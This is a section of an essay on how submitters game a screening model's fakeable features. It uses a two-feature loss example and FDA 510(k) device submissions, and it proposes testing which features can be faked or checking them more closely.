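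### Features that are costly to fake

Excluding every feature that submitters can fake would stop masking but throw away useful information. To see how much, add a second feature to the one-feature model. Nobody can fake it, but it measures quality with random noise of variance 1. If v is its weight, the loss becomes

loss = (1 − w − v)² + k · w⁴ + v²

For k = 1, the losses are as follows.

| Features used | Refitting until it settles | Best committed weights |
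|---|---|---|
| Only the one submitters can fake | 0.318 | 0.289 |
| Only the one they can't | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both | 0.205 | 0.188 |

The best committed weights are 0.5 on the feature that submitters can fake and 0.25 on the other. Adding the second feature reduces the loss by about a third, which is much more than switching from refitting to commitment does. But an analyst who looked only at the historical pool would give the second feature no weight, because the first is a perfect predictor when there is no masking.

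Adding a second feature makes refitting less safe in one respect. Refitting stops settling once k is above 2, compared with 4 with one feature, because the organisation has an alternative and drops the masked feature more readily.

The features in the 510(k) model that are hard to fake, such as product type, provide little information about whether one ventilator is safer than another. Independent tests of the devices would provide that information.

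The FDA could find out which of the screening model's features are easy to fake by paying people who prepare 510(k) submissions to lower the scores of a sample of old files without changing the devices. This would be similar to the second stage of the Kenyan experiment and wouldn't require waiting for recalls. The agency could then give less weight to the features that changed most, or check them more closely.

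Closer checking may be the better choice. In the one-feature model, doubling the cost of masking halves every submitter's response, which cuts k from 1 to 0.25. The loss under ordinary refitting then falls from 0.318 to 0.152, about half the loss that the best committed weight achieves without the checks. The organisation also doesn't have to ignore its own data.
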